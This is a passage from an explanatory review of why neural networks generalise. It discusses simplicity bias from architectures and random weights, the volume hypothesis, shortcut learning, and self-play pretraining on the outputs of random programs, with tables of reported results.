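However, repetition is a narrow kind of simplicity. In the sequence 1011011101, the runs of 1s grow longer by one each time, with the last run cut short. This rule is short, but the shortest repeating block has seven symbols, so the sequence counts as fairly complex by this measure. A network that tends to repeat recent symbols would pass the test even if it had no general preference for short programs. The experiment is therefore good evidence that random weights produce a structured bias, but weak evidence that this bias resembles the universal prior.

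### The architecture as an adjustable prior

*Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (Mingard et al., 2025) studies the functions that random networks compute. According to Pakman and colleagues, it shows that a function's probability can fall roughly exponentially as its estimated complexity rises. In Bayesian terms, these probabilities are the prior, and the likelihood is how well each function accounts for the training labels.

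An exponential fall in prior weight matters because there are roughly 2ᴷ functions with a complexity of K bits. If each has a prior weight of about 2⁻ᴷ, every level of complexity has a similar total weight. Suppose the training data contain 100 yes/no labels, and the target function fits them all and has a complexity of 20 bits, giving it a weight of 2⁻²⁰. A function unrelated to the target fits all the labels with a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰, so the 200-bit functions that fit have a combined weight of only about 2⁻¹⁰⁰. If all functions had equal weight instead, about 2¹⁰⁰ of the 200-bit functions would fit by luck, and the target would have no more weight than any one of them.

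Mingard and colleagues also moved the networks towards a "chaotic" regime, in which small differences between inputs grow from layer to layer. This weakened the preference for simple functions and made generalisation worse. The result is stronger evidence than a correlation, because changing the prior also changed how well the networks generalised.

Not all neural networks favour simple functions. *Neural Redshift* (Teney et al., 2024) traces the preference to components such as the *ReLU*, which outputs max(0, z) for an input z. It finds that networks with random weights compute functions of a characteristic complexity, which is often low but can change with the choice of components. A one-input example suggests why. The function max(0, wx + b) bends at most once, whatever its weights, while sin(wx + b) completes about 16 waves between x = 0 and x = 1 if w is 100. Networks built from sine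 units with such large weights could favour rapidly varying functions even before training.

This finding limits the claim that networks generalise because they are neural networks. Designers have kept the components that worked on the problems they cared about, so the bias of current architectures partly reflects past experience with those problems. They can also choose a bias that suits a problem with rapid variation, where a preference for smooth functions would cause underfitting.

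### Random weights against gradient descent

Researchers disagree about how much of the bias comes from the architecture and how much from gradient descent. According to the *volume hypothesis*, which Chiang and colleagues proposed in 2022, most weight settings that fit the training data also generalise well, so gradient descent only has to find a typical one. Goldblum and colleagues largely agree, citing evidence that networks still generalise when trained without the randomness of stochastic gradient descent, and even without gradients.

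Experiments have given conflicting answers. Pakman and colleagues report that Peleg and Hein (2024) ran guess-and-check with up to 32 training examples and found that the resulting networks generalised worse than trained ones. Yang and colleagues (2026) used larger datasets and a method from molecular physics. In many cases, typical networks with a low training loss did at least as well as those trained by a carefully tuned optimiser.

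Pakman and colleagues suspected that the amount of data explained the conflict. They studied small image classifiers in which each weight is either −1 or 1. Their basic network has 75,958 weights and hence 2⁷⁵'⁹⁵⁸ settings. With 300 or 600 examples, settings that fit all the data are too rare to find by guessing, so they estimated the proportions with the *Wang–Landau algorithm*:

1. Start a random walk through the weight settings, with an equal estimate of the number of settings at each combination of training and test accuracy.
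2. Propose flipping a few weights. Always accept a move to a combination with a lower estimate, and accept a move to one with a higher estimate only with a probability equal to the old estimate divided by the new one.
3. After each step, raise the estimate for the current combination, which discourages the walk from returning there.
4. When the walk has visited all combinations about equally often, continue with smaller increases until the estimates settle.

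The estimates give the most common test accuracy among settings that fit every training example. For the basic network, the table compares this accuracy with the accuracy after gradient descent on MNIST digits and Fashion-MNIST clothing images.

| Training images | MNIST, typical random fit | MNIST, gradient descent | Fashion-MNIST, typical random fit | Fashion-MNIST, gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
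| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 31.7% | 58.8% |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 62.1% | 76.5% |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 67.3% | 76.4% |

With ten classes, a random choice among all functions that fit the data would be right 10% of the time on new images. Typical random fits do far better, even though they are chosen without gradient descent, so the architecture supplies a useful bias for these images. Gradient descent adds to this bias in every comparison, most of all with 30 images.

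Across two datasets and three architectures, the average advantage of gradient descent fell from 26.8 percentage points with 30 images to 13.6 with 300 and 10.7 with 600. Pakman and colleagues conclude that the optimiser matters most when data are scarce, and that the architecture matters more as data accumulate.

The error rates complicate this conclusion. With 30 MNIST images, the basic network's typical random fit made 1.7 times as many errors as gradient descent, and with 600 it made 2.2 times as many. On Fashion-MNIST, the ratio fell from 1.7 to 1.4. The ratio also rose on MNIST and fell on Fashion-MNIST for the other two architectures. With stochastic gradient descent, which uses small batches of examples, the gap in percentage points also widened between 300 and 600 images in three of the six comparisons. The results show that the two methods get closer in accuracy, but not that gradient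 descent would stop mattering with enough data. The networks were also small and had binary weights, which makes it hard to extrapolate to large modern models.

In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) instead start from trained networks and estimate the volume of the surrounding region of weights. They found smaller volumes for networks deliberately "poisoned" to generalise badly than for networks that generalised well. They consider this broadly consistent with the volume hypothesis but say that confirming any specific version needs more work.

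Pakman and colleagues regard large regions of weight space as a consequence of simplicity bias, not a separate explanation. Whether a network generalises well depends on the test data, which its weights do not determine, but its bias towards certain functions exists before anyone chooses a test. This seems right, because if the test labels followed a complicated rule, the same large regions would contain networks that generalise badly.

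### When the simplest rule is a shortcut

A bias towards simple functions can suit the training data but still lead a network to learn a *shortcut*, a simple rule that fails on other data. For example, a classifier for photographs of land birds and water birds may rely on the background, since water birds usually appear near water. The background is easier to recognise than the bird's anatomy, but relying on it gives the wrong answer for a water bird on land.

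Marty and colleagues add the length of a model's description to its total excess loss, and use this sum to predict when a network will abandon a shortcut. Suppose a rule that recognises the background takes 200 bits to describe and leaves an excess loss of 0.25 bits per photograph, while one that recognises the bird takes 2,000 bits and leaves 0.05. A learner that minimises the sum switches to the bird at 1,800/0.2 = 9,000 photographs. But a third rule might identify the photographer from small details and predict the label from that photographer's habits. If this rule takes 10,000 bits and leaves an excess loss of 0.01, it becomes the best choice at 200,000 photographs, so the learner relies on the bird only between 9,000 and 200,000. Beyond that, it may fail on pictures by new photographers.

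Marty and colleagues tested this prediction with altered MNIST images, where the task was to say whether a digit was small or large. Each image also had a colour that partly predicted the label, and a pattern of pixels along its right edge that identified the source of the image. Colour was the easy shortcut. The edge patterns were highly predictive, but using them required memorising a collection of patterns.

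To estimate the complexity of each feature, they shuffled the other features and measured how much excess loss a network accumulated while learning from the one left intact. By this measure, a feature is simple if the network learns it quickly. They then trained networks on datasets of different sizes and shuffled one feature at a time in the test images. If accuracy dropped sharply, the network had been relying on the shuffled feature.

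As the data increased, the networks switched from relying on colour to relying on digit shape. In the experiments with edge patterns, they relied most on digit shape at intermediate data sizes and then switched to the patterns. Making colour less predictive made the first switch happen earlier, and enlarging the collection of edge patterns delayed the second. Across all variants, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976. However, the networks changed gradually, while the theory predicts an abrupt switch because it includes only rules that use one kind of feature.

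More data thus improved accuracy on images from new sources in one case and reduced it in the other. Marty and colleagues suggest that limiting training data can sometimes prevent a network from learning a complicated but unreliable rule. In practice, this requires knowing that the network has moved past the simple shortcut but has not yet learned the complicated one, which one cannot tell from the training loss.

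The close match is also limited evidence about simplicity in general, because complexity here means how slowly a similar network learns a feature by itself. The experiment therefore shows that learning speed and predictive value together determine which feature a network uses. A different feature could be simple for a different architecture. Marty and colleagues add that pre-training can make a complex feature easier to learn, so that a network starts using it after fewer examples.

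### Training on the outputs of random programs

If an architecture's own bias is too narrow, a designer can try to teach the network a broader one. The training mixture acts as a sequence model's prior, so training on the outputs of random programs should give the model something like the universal prior, with a limit on how long each program may run. Grau-Moya and colleagues (2024) trained networks this way in *Learning Universal Predictors* to approximate Solomonoff induction in context. *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues, 2026) reports that those networks also transferred to algorithmic processes absent from training.

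Cowsik and colleagues extended the method by training a second network, the generator, to write the programs. The programs use a language with eight basic instructions, which move along a tape of cells that each hold a number from 0 to 255, change the current number, repeat a loop, or read and print a number. Ten more symbols stand for common combinations of these instructions. The program +[.++] adds 1 to a cell that starts at 0, then repeatedly prints the cell and adds 2, so it outputs 1, 3, 5, 7 and so on. Every string of instructions runs without an error. Programs can read random numbers, so one program may produce many outputs.

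In each round, the generator writes programs, a computer runs them, and the other network, the learner, trains to predict the outputs. The generator earns more reward for a program when the weight changes its output would cause in the learner align more closely with the learner's recent progress. Rewarding difficulty alone would work poorly, because the generator could make outputs harder to predict just by adding random numbers. Random numbers change the weights in no consistent direction, so they should earn little reward.

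For comparison, Cowsik and colleagues also trained learners on programs from a fixed prior of this kind, with each symbol drawn at random. In 164 million such programs they found 1,526 whose outputs were arithmetic sequences, but none that produced Fibonacci, geometric, quadratic or cubic sequences. The trained generators had produced all of these by round 512, with 1,024 new programs per round.

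Neither network trained on natural data. The table shows the loss, in bits per byte, of learners with 1 million parameters on unseen data. Assigning every byte value the same probability gives a loss of 8 bits per byte. For the middle column, the researchers shuffled the rewards among the programs, so a program's reward no longer depended on its own output.

| Test data | Random programs | Generator with shuffled rewards | Generator with correct rewards |
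|---|---|---|---|
| Web text | 7.75 | 5.96 | 5.34 |
| C source code | 7.92 | 4.79 | 4.16 |
| Melodies | 7.09 | 3.26 | 2.20 |
| Speech (8-bit audio) | 3.93 | 2.91 | 2.27 |
| Photographs (CIFAR-10) | 7.83 | 7.14 | 5.96 |
| DNA | 3.02 | 2.50 | 2.29 |
| Random bytes | 8.02 | 8.02 | 8.02 |

The learners learned something useful for natural data. On DNA, knowing that the file uses only eight symbols is enough to reach a loss of 3 bits, so the learner must have used some further regularity to reach 2.29. The loss on random bytes stayed just above 8 bits because they contain no pattern to find.

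The results with shuffled rewards make the explanation less certain. With shuffled rewards, the procedure retained about three-quarters of the improvement on text and melodies, but only 37% on photographs. Correct rewards helped on every kind of natural data, but much of the gain over random programs must have come from other parts of the procedure, such as repeating earlier programs and making small changes to them.

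Cowsik and colleagues also trained larger models, up to about 24 million parameters, and fitted the loss to E + A × compute⁻ᵅ, where E is a floor that more compute cannot lower. For web text, α was 0.123, so ten times the compute removes about a quarter of the loss above the floor. Published values of α for models trained on text are between 0.048 and 0.099. Models with similar exponents can still have different losses, because the floor is higher for a model that has not been trained on English. Llama 2 compresses Wikipedia to about 0.7 bits per byte, compared with 5.34 in the table, although it is also thousands of times larger.

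Transfer from the random programs was weak even though any possible program could be sampled. A small sample from a nearly universal prior contains mostly trivial programs, and a network with limited training learns little from them. Cowsik and colleagues also trained learners on sentences from random grammars, a narrower kind of data. These did better than the self-play learners on text and code but worse on images, music and speech, so the best training data depended on the test.

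### Learning new tasks from generated data

In-context tests show more directly whether the learner has learned how to learn. Cowsik and colleagues gave it several solved examples of a task, followed by a new input. With enough examples, it was almost always right when reversing strings, looking up paired items, and tracking a stack (a list in which the last item added is the first removed). More examples also made it better at finding the largest or smallest number and at adding two numbers, with totals wrapping around after 255. The learner trained on random programs showed little evidence of in-context learning, and the one trained on grammars did well mainly at looking up pairs.

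On the addition task, the learner first predicted common numbers, then copied numbers from the prompt, and its predictions became less confident after several mistakes. After about four examples, it added the lower four binary digits correctly, and by eight it added the upper four correctly too. Its weights stayed fixed throughout.

Training on generated data also reduced the amount of natural data needed later. A network that started from the self-play weights finished training on environmental sounds after 320 million tokens, compared with 496 million from random weights. For photographs, the figures were 421 million and 588 million. By the end of training, the difference in loss was much smaller. The token counts exclude self-play. Cowsik and colleagues also used natural data, in the form of the loss on web text and DNA, to choose settings such as learning rates, though never to update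 the weights.

Ebtekar and colleagues caution that program-generated data cannot by themselves explain success on unseen inputs. The longest self-play runs used about 34 billion bytes, enough for some 8 million of the 256⁴⁰⁹⁶ possible sequences of 4,096 bytes. Natural text or music almost never appears among these training sequences. Two networks could therefore have the same loss on all the programs' outputs and make completely different predictions for a melody. The No Free Lunch theorem applies even if the training sequences come from a universal prior, because the network is trained only on the sequences, not on the rule that produced them.

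The architecture and the optimiser must therefore partly determine how the learner applies what it learned from programs to other data. Ebtekar and colleagues recommend studying the bias that successful systems have before training. Cowsik and colleagues show that the choice of programs matters a great deal, but they used the same Transformer design in all their comparisons. Training other architectures on the same programs would show how much of the transfer depends on that design.
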